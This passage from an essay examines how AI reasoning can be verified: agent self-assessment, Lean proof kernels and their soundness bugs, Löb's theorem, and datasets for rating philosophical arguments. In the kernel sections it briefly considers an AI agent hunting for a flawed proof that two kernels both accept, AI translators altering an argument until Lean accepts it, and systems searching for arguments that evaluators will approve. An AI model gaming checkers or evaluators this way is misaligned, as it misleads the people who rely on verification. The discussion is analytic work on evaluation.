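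This puts the burden of proof on the veto, which seems wrong for an agent that nobody has tested. In Agolli's own example, deferring is better by 800 points if there is no signal. But the burden matters less if the agent is cautious about acting, and Agolli gives a warning more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes. The agent in the software case could report the security hole as a contested finding, ask for verification, or put off any step it couldn't undo.

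A conflict should also lead to an investigation that tests the disputed inference by a different method from the one that produced it. In the software case, an engineer could try the attack on an isolated copy of the library. Designers can reduce later conflicts by giving the self-assessment the missing signal, or a record of how often the agent has been right to resist. With the signal, the self-assessment in the table would approve all 140 retained conclusions, and the agent would lose none of the good ones. But the self-assessment would still need its own checks so that it could reject a conclusion when the signal was wrong.

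Agolli proposes four tests of his assumptions and recommendations:

- **Is there a useful signal?** Researchers would collect reasoning whose soundness they know, including bad reasoning with true conclusions and good reasoning from misleading information. They would then measure how well a signal separates the two in cases where the agent has received a warning and its self-assessment has rejected the conclusion.
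- **Is the self-assessment cut off from it?** Changing the signal should change what the agent keeps but not how it assesses its conclusions. Changing the evaluator's record should do the opposite when the signal is strong.
- **Which repair works?** Researchers would compare the veto, training for agreement, and sharing the signal on cases that they had kept out of training.
- **Has the judgment changed, or only the report?** A model might learn to report approval while still being able to locate the error when someone asks in another way.

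Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, come close to the measurement that the first test requires. They trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps in Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning from a map of the computation behind each step. When it caught 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in school word problems. A correct step was therefore about 13 times as likely as a faulty one to go unflagged in arithmetic, and about 4 times as likely in word problems.

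In Agolli's example, a signal's ratio must exceed 9 to be better than always deferring, and about 15 to justify overriding the self-assessment's rejections. The arithmetic result would pass only the lower threshold, and the word-problem result would pass neither. The classifier is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information when selecting what to keep.

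## Proof checkers and the rules they take for granted

A proof checker is a program that tests mathematical proofs against a fixed list of rules that anyone can read. It is a much simpler evaluator than a language model, whose output when assessing an argument is hard to predict, even for its developers. Lean is the most relevant proof checker here, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies use it to check mathematics written by AI.

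A Lean user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof with no gaps. For long proofs, most authors, human or AI, give instructions called tactics instead of writing out every step. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, and a separate component called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that Lean's soundness therefore does not depend on the tactics. A faulty tactic or a dishonest author can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.

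### A proof by modus ponens

Here is a very short theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem light (P Q : Prop) (h₁ : P) (h₂ : P → Q) : Q :=
  h₂ h₁
```

The first line is the statement. It assumes two propositions P and Q, a proof h₁ of P, and a proof h₂ of "if P then Q", and it promises a proof of Q. The second line is the proof. In Lean, as *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a program has the right type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, much like Prawitz's method for turning grounds for A into grounds for B. The kernel proceeds as follows:

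1. h₂ has type P → Q, so it needs an input of type P.
2. h₁ has type P, so it is a suitable input.
3. Applying a function of type P → Q to an input of type P gives something of type Q, so "h₂ h₁" has type Q.
4. The statement promised something of type Q, so the proof passes.

Suppose an author tried to affirm the consequent by using the same second line when h₁ was a proof of Q and the goal was P. The kernel would stop at step 2, because h₂ needs a proof of P and h₁ is not one.

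If the kernel has no bugs and the computer worked properly, the kernel's acceptance of the proof shows that Q follows from P and "if P then Q" by Lean's rules. It does not show that P is true, since the theorem assumes P. It also isn't independent evidence that modus ponens is valid, because the rule used in step 3 is modus ponens itself, which the programmers built into the kernel. If they had instead built in a rule for running functions backwards, the kernel would accept the fallacy of affirming the consequent just as reliably.

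### What the statement means

The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean will still accept its definition, though nobody will be able to prove the statement.

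A misstatement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Rute (2025) shows in *A better Lean checker* how to redefine "+" on the natural numbers to mean multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof of "1 + 0 = 0", and its standard tools still display the theorem that way. The kernel has made no mistake, since 1 times 0 is 0. As a precaution, a person can write the statement in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator can then check that the submitted proof proves that statement and uses only permitted axioms.

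Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Even if the formal statement is correct, the original written argument may not work. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Lean's acceptance then shows that the formal statement has a proof, but not that the written argument was one. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no program could translate mathematical texts faithfully in every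 case, but this result doesn't establish how often a good translator succeeds.

### The enormous theorem

A checker can find mistakes in human mathematics even though it uses the same logic as mathematicians. The largest example so far concerns finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from "simple" groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long.

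Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a complete Lean proof, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. Translating the published arguments exposed many errors, mostly misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. Another 34 departures from the published record were more notable, and the most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) describes this as a technical result used in showing that the list of finite simple groups is complete. The theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

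The shared logic did not hide this error, because the error was a false assertion, which valid steps from true premises cannot reach. A tired referee may let such an assertion pass because it looks routine, but the kernel requires a proof, and the formalization cannot be finished without one. A rejection does not show why the proof is missing, because the kernel also rejects a correct argument that the translator has written down badly. Someone still had to find the counterexamples to show that the published proof was wrong.

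The classification also shows how much can depend on definitions. About 5,600 lines of Lean define the terms in the theorem, including the sporadic groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof can be evidence for the definitions it relies on. If one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and no proof of it would pass. But this only covers mistakes that make the list too short. A definition so loose that it fitted extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so people still need to read those 5,600 lines.

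### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Someone may still ask why she should trust the kernel's rules. For propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", the truth-table argument shows that modus ponens preserves truth, and similar arguments cover the other rules. A proof is a finite series of such steps, so it never leads from truths to a contradiction. This defence is rule-circular, but it needs very little mathematics, and a student could write it out in Lean.

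Lean's whole theory is much stronger than propositional logic, and a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 prevents it from vouching for itself in this way. His second incompleteness theorem applies to any formal theory T that meets three conditions:

- A computer program could list T's axioms.
- T includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, coded as numbers, and to derive basic facts about them.
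- T is consistent, which means that it does not prove a contradiction.

The theorem states that T cannot then prove the arithmetical statement that expresses T's consistency in the standard way. T also cannot prove that all its theorems are true, because a proof of its consistency would follow.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 makes the limit more precise. It needs only the first two conditions. Let S be any statement in T's language, and let "provable" mean provable in T. If T proves "if S is provable, then S", then T already proves S. The proof runs as follows:

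1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".
2. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then S". It is also provable that L is provable, so S is provable by modus ponens. T contains a formal version of this reasoning, so T proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
3. By hypothesis, T proves "if S is provable, then S". So T proves "if L is provable, then S".
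4. The last statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can confirm any proof it contains, so T proves "L is provable".
6. From 3 and 5, by modus ponens, T proves S.

L closely resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox that caused a problem for Simchen's reply to the Tortoise, except that L uses "provable" where the Curry sentence uses "true". With that change, the reasoning leads to a theorem instead of a paradox.

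Gödel's result follows if S is "0 = 1". A theory that proved its own consistency would prove that "0 = 1" is not provable. It would therefore prove "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem is a mathematical counterpart of Dogramaci's complaint that a circular argument is redundant at best. T can prove that its proofs of S are trustworthy only when it proves S anyway. Proofs of a theory's own consistency also face a bad company problem, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Among theories that meet the first two conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that the theory is inconsistent.

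To prove a strong theory consistent, a mathematician therefore has to assume something that the theory does not prove. The assumptions need not be stronger than the theory in every respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used methods mostly weaker than ordinary arithmetic, plus one principle of induction that goes beyond it, to prove arithmetic consistent. For Lean, the usual approach is to build a model, a collection of sets in which all the theory's rules hold. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof of this kind, which assumes the standard axioms of set theory and, for every whole number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that their existence cannot be proved from the standard axioms.

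A person who doubts all strong theories will find that assumption no easier to accept than Lean itself. But most doubts about Lean are more specific. For example, some people worried about its treatment of nested inductive types, a complicated way of defining kinds of objects in terms of one another. A model in set theory can relieve that worry for someone who already trusts set theory. People rarely doubt modus ponens, since weaker and stronger theories both use it.

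### Checkers that verify checkers

Sound rules don't make a proof checker reliable if its program doesn't follow them. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) examines this problem for HOL Light, a proof checker whose kernel is about 400 lines of code. The small kernel makes a full verification feasible, and Harrison did much of it using HOL Light itself.

Gödel's theorem implies that HOL Light cannot prove its own logic consistent if that logic is consistent, so Harrison proved two related results instead. In the first, HOL Light proves the consistency of a version of its logic that lacks the axiom that an infinite collection exists. In the second, HOL Light is given an extra axiom, about a much larger infinite collection, and proves the consistency of its original logic. In both cases the system doing the proving assumes more than the system it verifies. Harrison's proofs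 covered a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel, with no rules for introducing definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added those rules and proved that a working kernel, written in the programming language CakeML, follows the logic. They used a related checker, HOL4, and also had to assume a sufficiently rich set theory.

Jared Davis designed another checker, Milawa, around a more modest kind of self-verification. Its first level accepts only tiny steps. Davis used it to prove that a second level, which takes larger steps, accepts only statements that the first level could prove, and he repeated this through a series of increasingly powerful levels. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because none of these proofs establishes that the first level's theorems are *true*. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved that too, down to the machine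 code, but in HOL4, which has a stronger logic.

The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, is closer to Lean. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to write a checker for most of Coq's language and to prove that the checker accepts only what Coq's rules allow. They had to assume that every proof in the language simplifies to a final form in finitely many steps. That assumption implies that Coq's theory is consistent, so Coq can't prove the assumption unless the theory is inconsistent.

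*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete second checker for Lean, written in Lean, and took the first steps towards verifying it. The proof was still unfinished in the summer of 2026, when a series of kernel bugs made verification urgent. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, then supervised Claude in writing a new kernel called con-leche and proving it consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it rules out programming mistakes in the kernel.

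The official Lean kernel checked this proof, and con-leche was written because that kernel had bugs. The check is therefore somewhat circular, but it is still informative because, unlike the seven-line defence of "tonk", it could easily have failed. If con-leche contained a mistake that let it accept contradictions, the claim that it is consistent would be false, and the official kernel would accept a proof of that claim only if the proof exploited one of the kernel's own bugs. Most mistakes in con-leche would have made the proof impossible to finish.

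A fault in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into machine instructions, could still let a bad proof through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Compiler faults could let a bad proof pass both checkers only if two different compilers both failed.

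### Separately written kernels

Developers can guard against kernel bugs by verifying the kernel or by checking proofs with several kernels. Lean can export a complete proof as a file, which a kernel written by someone else can check on another machine. The main outside kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that this arrangement worked well for years, with very few serious bugs, until AI models became good at finding them. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

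Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted an invalid disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain nested inductive types. Nanoda did check that part, but it omitted a different check and so wrongly accepted the expression the disproof placed there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

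If authors made mistakes at random, one proof would hardly ever trigger unrelated bugs in two kernels. Using two kernels is therefore a good guard against honest errors, but it offers less protection against an author who searches for a flawed proof that both will accept. Some people worry that an AI agent might do this when the real proof is too hard. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

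The Cambridge computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubted that second kernels were worth the trouble. In Paulson (2026), *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares storing complete proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura had some evidence against this view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two kernels have many different weaknesses, but not how often a second kernel helps in ordinary use, because Selsam was looking for bugs.

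Different kernels can also share bugs. Lean's notes on a later release describe a bug that let both the official kernel and nanoda accept a proof of a contradiction, though the developers believe lean4lean, Carneiro's checker, does not have it. Lean4lean did have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because Carneiro copied that part of its design from the official kernel. A third kernel may therefore catch errors that two others miss, but how much it adds depends partly on where its code came from.

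The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares 36 checkers written in languages from Rust to COBOL. In the round under way in late November 2026, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Six other checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, four of the six seem to be two pairs of closely related programs.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including con-leche, con-ron and nanoda, and a single command runs them all. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. All of these kernels implement the same theory, so if the theory contained a contradiction, kernels that implemented it correctly would accept a proof of that contradiction, no matter how many people had written them.

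## Judging philosophical arguments without an answer key

Suppose an AI reasoner argues that eating meat is wrong. A developer could translate the argument into Lean and confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people who reject the conclusion will usually reject one of the premises. The developer can't look up which premises are true, and no experiment will settle the moral ones.

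Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions like this conceptual, meaning that nobody has access to the right answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether people have free will is one example. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with others. Mathematicians can work out whether a list of requirements for a voting system is consistent, for instance, but which requirements a fair system should meet is a conceptual question.

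A developer needs an answer key to measure an evaluator's false positive rate, but in philosophy she can only ask philosophers, who disagree. She might instead try to justify the evaluator's methods, as Boghossian tried to justify modus ponens.

### Intuition, counterexample and explanation

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample. On one old definition, knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people judge that she doesn't know the time. If that judgment is correct, the case is a counterexample to the definition.

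In this argument, the step from the verdict on the clock to the failure of the definition is ordinary deduction, which Boghossian's defence could cover. But the verdict itself is an intuition, and his principle (L) entitles people only to rules that help give a word its meaning. Perhaps nobody could understand "know" without accepting some verdicts, such as that people can't know something false. But when philosophers argue about a difficult case, they all seem to understand the word, so understanding it can't require either verdict. Boghossian could answer that they have different concepts, but then they would be talking about different things, and neither would have refuted the other. So the defence helps least in the cases that philosophers argue about.

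Philosophers also use inference to the best explanation, for instance when they prefer a theory of ethics because it accounts for many separate moral judgments. This rule isn't plausibly meaning-constituting either, since a person can have the concept of explanation without being disposed to accept the best one. The best-known circular defence of the rule is the no-miracles argument. It says that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true, so their truth best explains their success. Scientists arrived at these theories by inferring the best explanation, so the rule tends to lead to truth. The argument is circular because it is itself an inference to the best explanation. Its defenders reply, much as Alston did about perception, that a reliable process can justify a belief. Newman (2010), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological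 version of the generality problem*, argues that this reply fails because the process behind any belief belongs to many kinds at once, some more reliable than others, and it is unclear which kind should count.

The bad company problem arises here too. Enoch and Schechter, who object to a circular defence of inference to the best explanation, invent a rival rule called Inference to the Third Worst Explanation. Someone could use this rule to defend itself. Suppose nearly all her predictions have been false. One very bad explanation is that her rule is reliable and she has been extraordinarily unlucky. If this is the third worst explanation on her list, then by her rule she should believe it.

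Enoch and Schechter's own pragmatic account offers the strongest case for extending some defence to philosophical methods, because it depends on projects that people are rationally required to pursue, rather than on meaning. They think intuitions about morality and about what is possible are plausibly basic methods for most adults, and one of the required projects is deciding what to do. Someone wondering whether to break a promise in order to help a stranger has to start from some judgment about what matters. If all such judgments were worthless, she would have no hope of deciding well.

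This is a good reason not to dismiss intuition altogether, but it won't settle many philosophical disputes. Enoch and Schechter defend only a prima facie justification, which other considerations can defeat, perhaps including the discovery that equally thoughtful people have the opposite intuition. They also allow that a close relative of inference to the best explanation might work as well as the rule itself, and presumably different ways of using intuitions might also work equally well. Two philosophers could give different weights to intuition and simplicity, each defend their method this way, and reach opposite conclusions about eating meat. A developer could not use the defence to decide which of them her evaluator should imitate.

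### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues think people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Their example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. One objection is that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. A utilitarian and her opponent can agree that this objection is sensible in general, but that it hardly matters when she has defended the theory only for finite cases.

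Cooper and colleagues collected 442 short texts, which they call positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. They paired these with 951 critiques, of which language models wrote 478. Six people, four of them authors of the paper, gave 1,458 ratings in all. Emery Cooper gave 946 of them and Caspar Oesterheld 211. Each rating consists of seven scores between 0 and 1:

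| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| centrality | how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| correctness | how much of what the critique states is true |
| clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
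| overall | how good it is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength represents how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position gives X and Y a 50% chance each, independently, and argues that Z is true if either of them is, which makes Z 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be 50% likely, a third less than before, so a critique of X has a centrality of about one third. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is one half and the product is one sixth, which matches the proportional fall in Z's probability from 75% to 62.5%.

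Raters start from this product to choose an overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. Under the rubric, they must also treat appeals to authority as having no strength. For example, a critic of dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, gets no credit for mentioning that most philosophers reject it.

Cooper and colleagues score a model mainly by whether it ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. If the expert gave them 0.9 and 0.2, a model that reverses the order loses 0.7, and one that gives them equal scores loses 0.35. GPT-5, the newest model in the ranking (released in August 2025), did best, with an average loss of 0.080. Random scores would have lost 0.173. A second measure compares the scores themselves. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139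 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. These results date from September 2025, and more capable models have appeared since, so they are a poor guide to the best current models' performance.

The raters also tested their idea that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions. Four of them rated the same 52 critiques, two others rated some of these, and all six then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and three remained large.

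One of the three was about an intuition. The position was that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that this view oddly counts a person whose government removes their legs at birth as unfree to walk, but not a person born without legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Still, the raters found that intuitions caused much less trouble than differences over what a text meant. That supports their approach, though they admit that a different group of raters might have gotten different results.

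### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that no one can validly infer what ought to be the case purely from what is the case. One position in the dataset claims to do so, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain statements of fact. One short critique was that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and a perfect score for correctness.

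The experts are right, because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. In the same way, "Dahlia believes that the moon is made of cheese" can be true whatever the moon is made of. Another critique in the dataset points to premise 2 instead. If all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

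Opus identified premise 1 as describing a belief, then objected that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. It probably did so because the objection resembles a familiar one that is often correct, and it didn't check whether the objection applied here. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. They found that showing models worked examples prevented only some of these failures.

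A reader can see Opus's mistake without knowing whether an "ought" can follow from an "is". The comparison with the moon uses only steps that both sides accept, as Dummett recommended for real disputes. A developer can therefore catch some bad philosophical judgments without an answer key. Premise 2 is less obviously a moral claim, since it doesn't mention morality, and a determined defender of the argument could deny that it is one.

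### Models that helped to build the test

Language models helped make the dataset, which introduces two small circularities. The team had models write a large number of critiques and had its best model judges rate them. From the critiques on which the judges disagreed and some that they rated highly, a person made the final selection to add to the dataset. This works well for finding difficult items, and it can reveal bad critiques that all the judges rate highly. But if all the judges wrongly gave a good critique a low rating, neither criterion would have included it.

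Cooper also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges. Rechecking only such disagreements corrects some of a rater's mistakes and moves her ratings closer to the models', but it misses the mistakes she shares with them. The resulting bias toward the models is probably small. The dataset preserves every original rating, and the comparison of GPT-5 with Oesterheld used Cooper's first ratings. When she rechecked most of her ratings on the shared set of 52 while seeing the models' judgments, she felt that rechecking helped much more than seeing the judgments did.

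A bigger problem is that a judge could get many of the rankings right by recognising only the style of the prose. In this dataset, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team are almost always strong. A judge that relied on style would be of little use for comparing two critiques by the same model.

### The Counterexample Game

Graduate students in philosophy sometimes pass the time by proposing a definition, finding a counterexample and repairing the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play this game with 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert, lying and forgiving. Drucker wrote a simple first definition for each. One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. In the main version, Claude Opus 4.5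 played both parts for ten rounds, six times per concept. In another version, three older or weaker models took random turns for 50 rounds.

Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid. To check its verdicts, five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of the counterexamples from Opus's own games. Everyone accepted some of them, such as a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing, offered against the first definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". The raters disagreed about others. One definition was that accusing someone is saying that they did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again". Three raters accepted it, one thought the mother was accusing the child, and one found the definition ambiguous.

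Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the humans' majority verdict, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans.

Opus's agreement with the human majority doesn't show that it is a better judge than the humans, because a majority vote smooths out the quirks of individual raters and is easier to agree with than any one of them. Against individual humans, Opus's kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, which still looks slightly better than the humans did with each other. But Opus agreed with individual humans on 64% of verdicts, while humans agreed with each other on about 68%. Its kappa is higher because it accepted 60% of the counterexamples and the humans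 accepted 32% on average, so chance alone would make Opus and a human agree about 46% of the time, compared with about 57% for two humans. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.33 for Opus and about 0.26 for the humans.

Opus's greater leniency matters more to anyone who wants to use it as an evaluator. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Counting each human's verdict separately, Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that humans accepted, but also 47% of those they rejected. When Opus accepted a counterexample, the chance that a given human would accept it therefore rose only from 32% to 47%. When Opus rejected one, the chance fell to 10%, so its rejections were much more informative.

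These percentages are calculated as if the human verdicts were correct, but there is no answer key to confirm that they are. The agreement does show that the verdicts aren't just noise, because Opus and the humans must have responded to some of the same features of the counterexamples. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct, because Opus learned from human writing, including philosophers' discussions of knowledge, lying and consent. If most philosophers share a mistaken intuition, Opus has probably picked it up, and asking more people with the same education won't reveal the mistake.

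How much this matters depends on the question. What counts as a game depends largely on how people use the word "game", so a model that has learned human usage has much of the relevant evidence. But a model could reproduce every human intuition about whether God exists and still be wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on how people use words.

Disagreements can also be informative. One counterexample involved children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted this as a game, citing ordinary usage, developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five humans said it wasn't one. Usage is relevant to what a word means, but Opus would get no credit for mentioning the experts under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

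The definitions didn't improve much. In the 50-round games they grew from 11 words to 95 on average, mostly by adding special cases, while Opus's ratings of their accuracy levelled off after two rounds. When Opus played both parts, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid but only 17–30% of those from the later rounds. Opus is lenient and was judging its own counterexamples, so the true figures are probably lower, but it clearly didn't approve all of them. Drucker and Mahowald point out that human philosophers improve their definitions over long periods, though nobody tested whether people would do better than the models over a few quick rounds.

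### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI systems will have to do philosophy whether or not anyone asks them to. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. His main example is manipulation. People have a rough idea of the difference between persuading and manipulating someone, but that idea comes from dealings between people of broadly similar abilities. A system that could predict how someone would react to every possible wording would constantly face questions about which wordings were fair. It couldn't always ask the person, because the wording of the question might determine the answer.

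Carlsmith uses "human-like" philosophy to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether there is an objectively correct way to do philosophy, and suspects that in ethics there may not be. If there isn't, agreement with people's considered judgments is more than a stand-in for the truth. A developer still couldn't infer those judgments from people's present opinions, and different people might reach different conclusions on reflection. The standard is also somewhat circular, since people who reflect in a certain way may endorse that way of reflecting.

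Carlsmith separates being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, so he worries more about the disposition. He admits that philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate, because moral philosophers never get the kind of feedback forecasters get from predicting events that will soon happen, and a consensus among philosophers could be wrong. He still thinks developers can make progress with good examples of philosophical reasoning, expert evaluation, AI systems that help people evaluate arguments beyond their own ability, and tools for inspecting how a model reasons. He also thinks they don't have to solve every philosophical problem first, because many mistakes in philosophy do little lasting harm and recognising the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people, doesn't require subtle philosophy.

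### Wei Dai on what nobody understands about philosophy

The main reply to Carlsmith comes from Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who used to work on cryptography. In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubts that these tools can make up for human feedback that is slow, expensive and without a trustworthy foundation. Human evaluators may also approve bad arguments if a powerful system searches for arguments they will approve. Philosophers disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong, including some of its methods, so it isn't clear that AI systems should copy it.

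Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) raises an older worry behind these, that people understand what they are doing in philosophy much less well than what they are doing in mathematics and science. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, but a philosophical debate may continue indefinitely. He compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its answer at any time. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it already has.

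Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from the results in ways that change how one proposes and evaluates in future. If a developer trained a model on human evaluations and then searched for the arguments it rated most highly, that would copy only the evaluating, with no assurance that the other two parts can safely be left out. The Aunt Dahlia case is a mild example of what could go wrong, because a search for critiques that Opus 4 rated highly could have turned up the bad one.

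A commenter under the 2019 post proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and testing them against human reasoning they had not seen. If the models kept agreeing with people and with each other, we could grow more confident in them. Wei Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody had thought of them yet. This problem limits any collection of rated arguments, however careful the raters are. But it applies to human philosophers too, and people still have reason to trust some of them more than others. In a comment under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai grants that solving philosophical problems well enough for a good future may not be so hard, but thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

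A more ambitious reply is that philosophy is not special. In *The Rules of Thought*, Ichikawa and Jarvis argue that good philosophical inquiry is continuous with good inquiry in general, and Williamson holds something similar. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, on this view, AI systems able to do science and mathematics should be able to do philosophy too, but it judges Wei Dai more likely to be right. Wei Dai asks why, if philosophy is not special, people have partly formalised mathematics and scientific inference but have nothing comparable for philosophy. According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), Williamson favours precision over depth, formal models that make testable predictions, and close contact with other disciplines. These are sensible standards, but a judge could apply them all and still have to decide which premises to believe.

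The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he argues that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars go on existing after they pass out of sight. He also argues that general intelligence may bring philosophical ability with it, since evolution didn't select people for true philosophical beliefs. One of his proposals is that human philosophers judge which AI systems reason best, those systems judge the next generation, and so on. This works only if each judge can recognise reasoning better than its own, and a flaw that the first judges can't see may survive in every generation.

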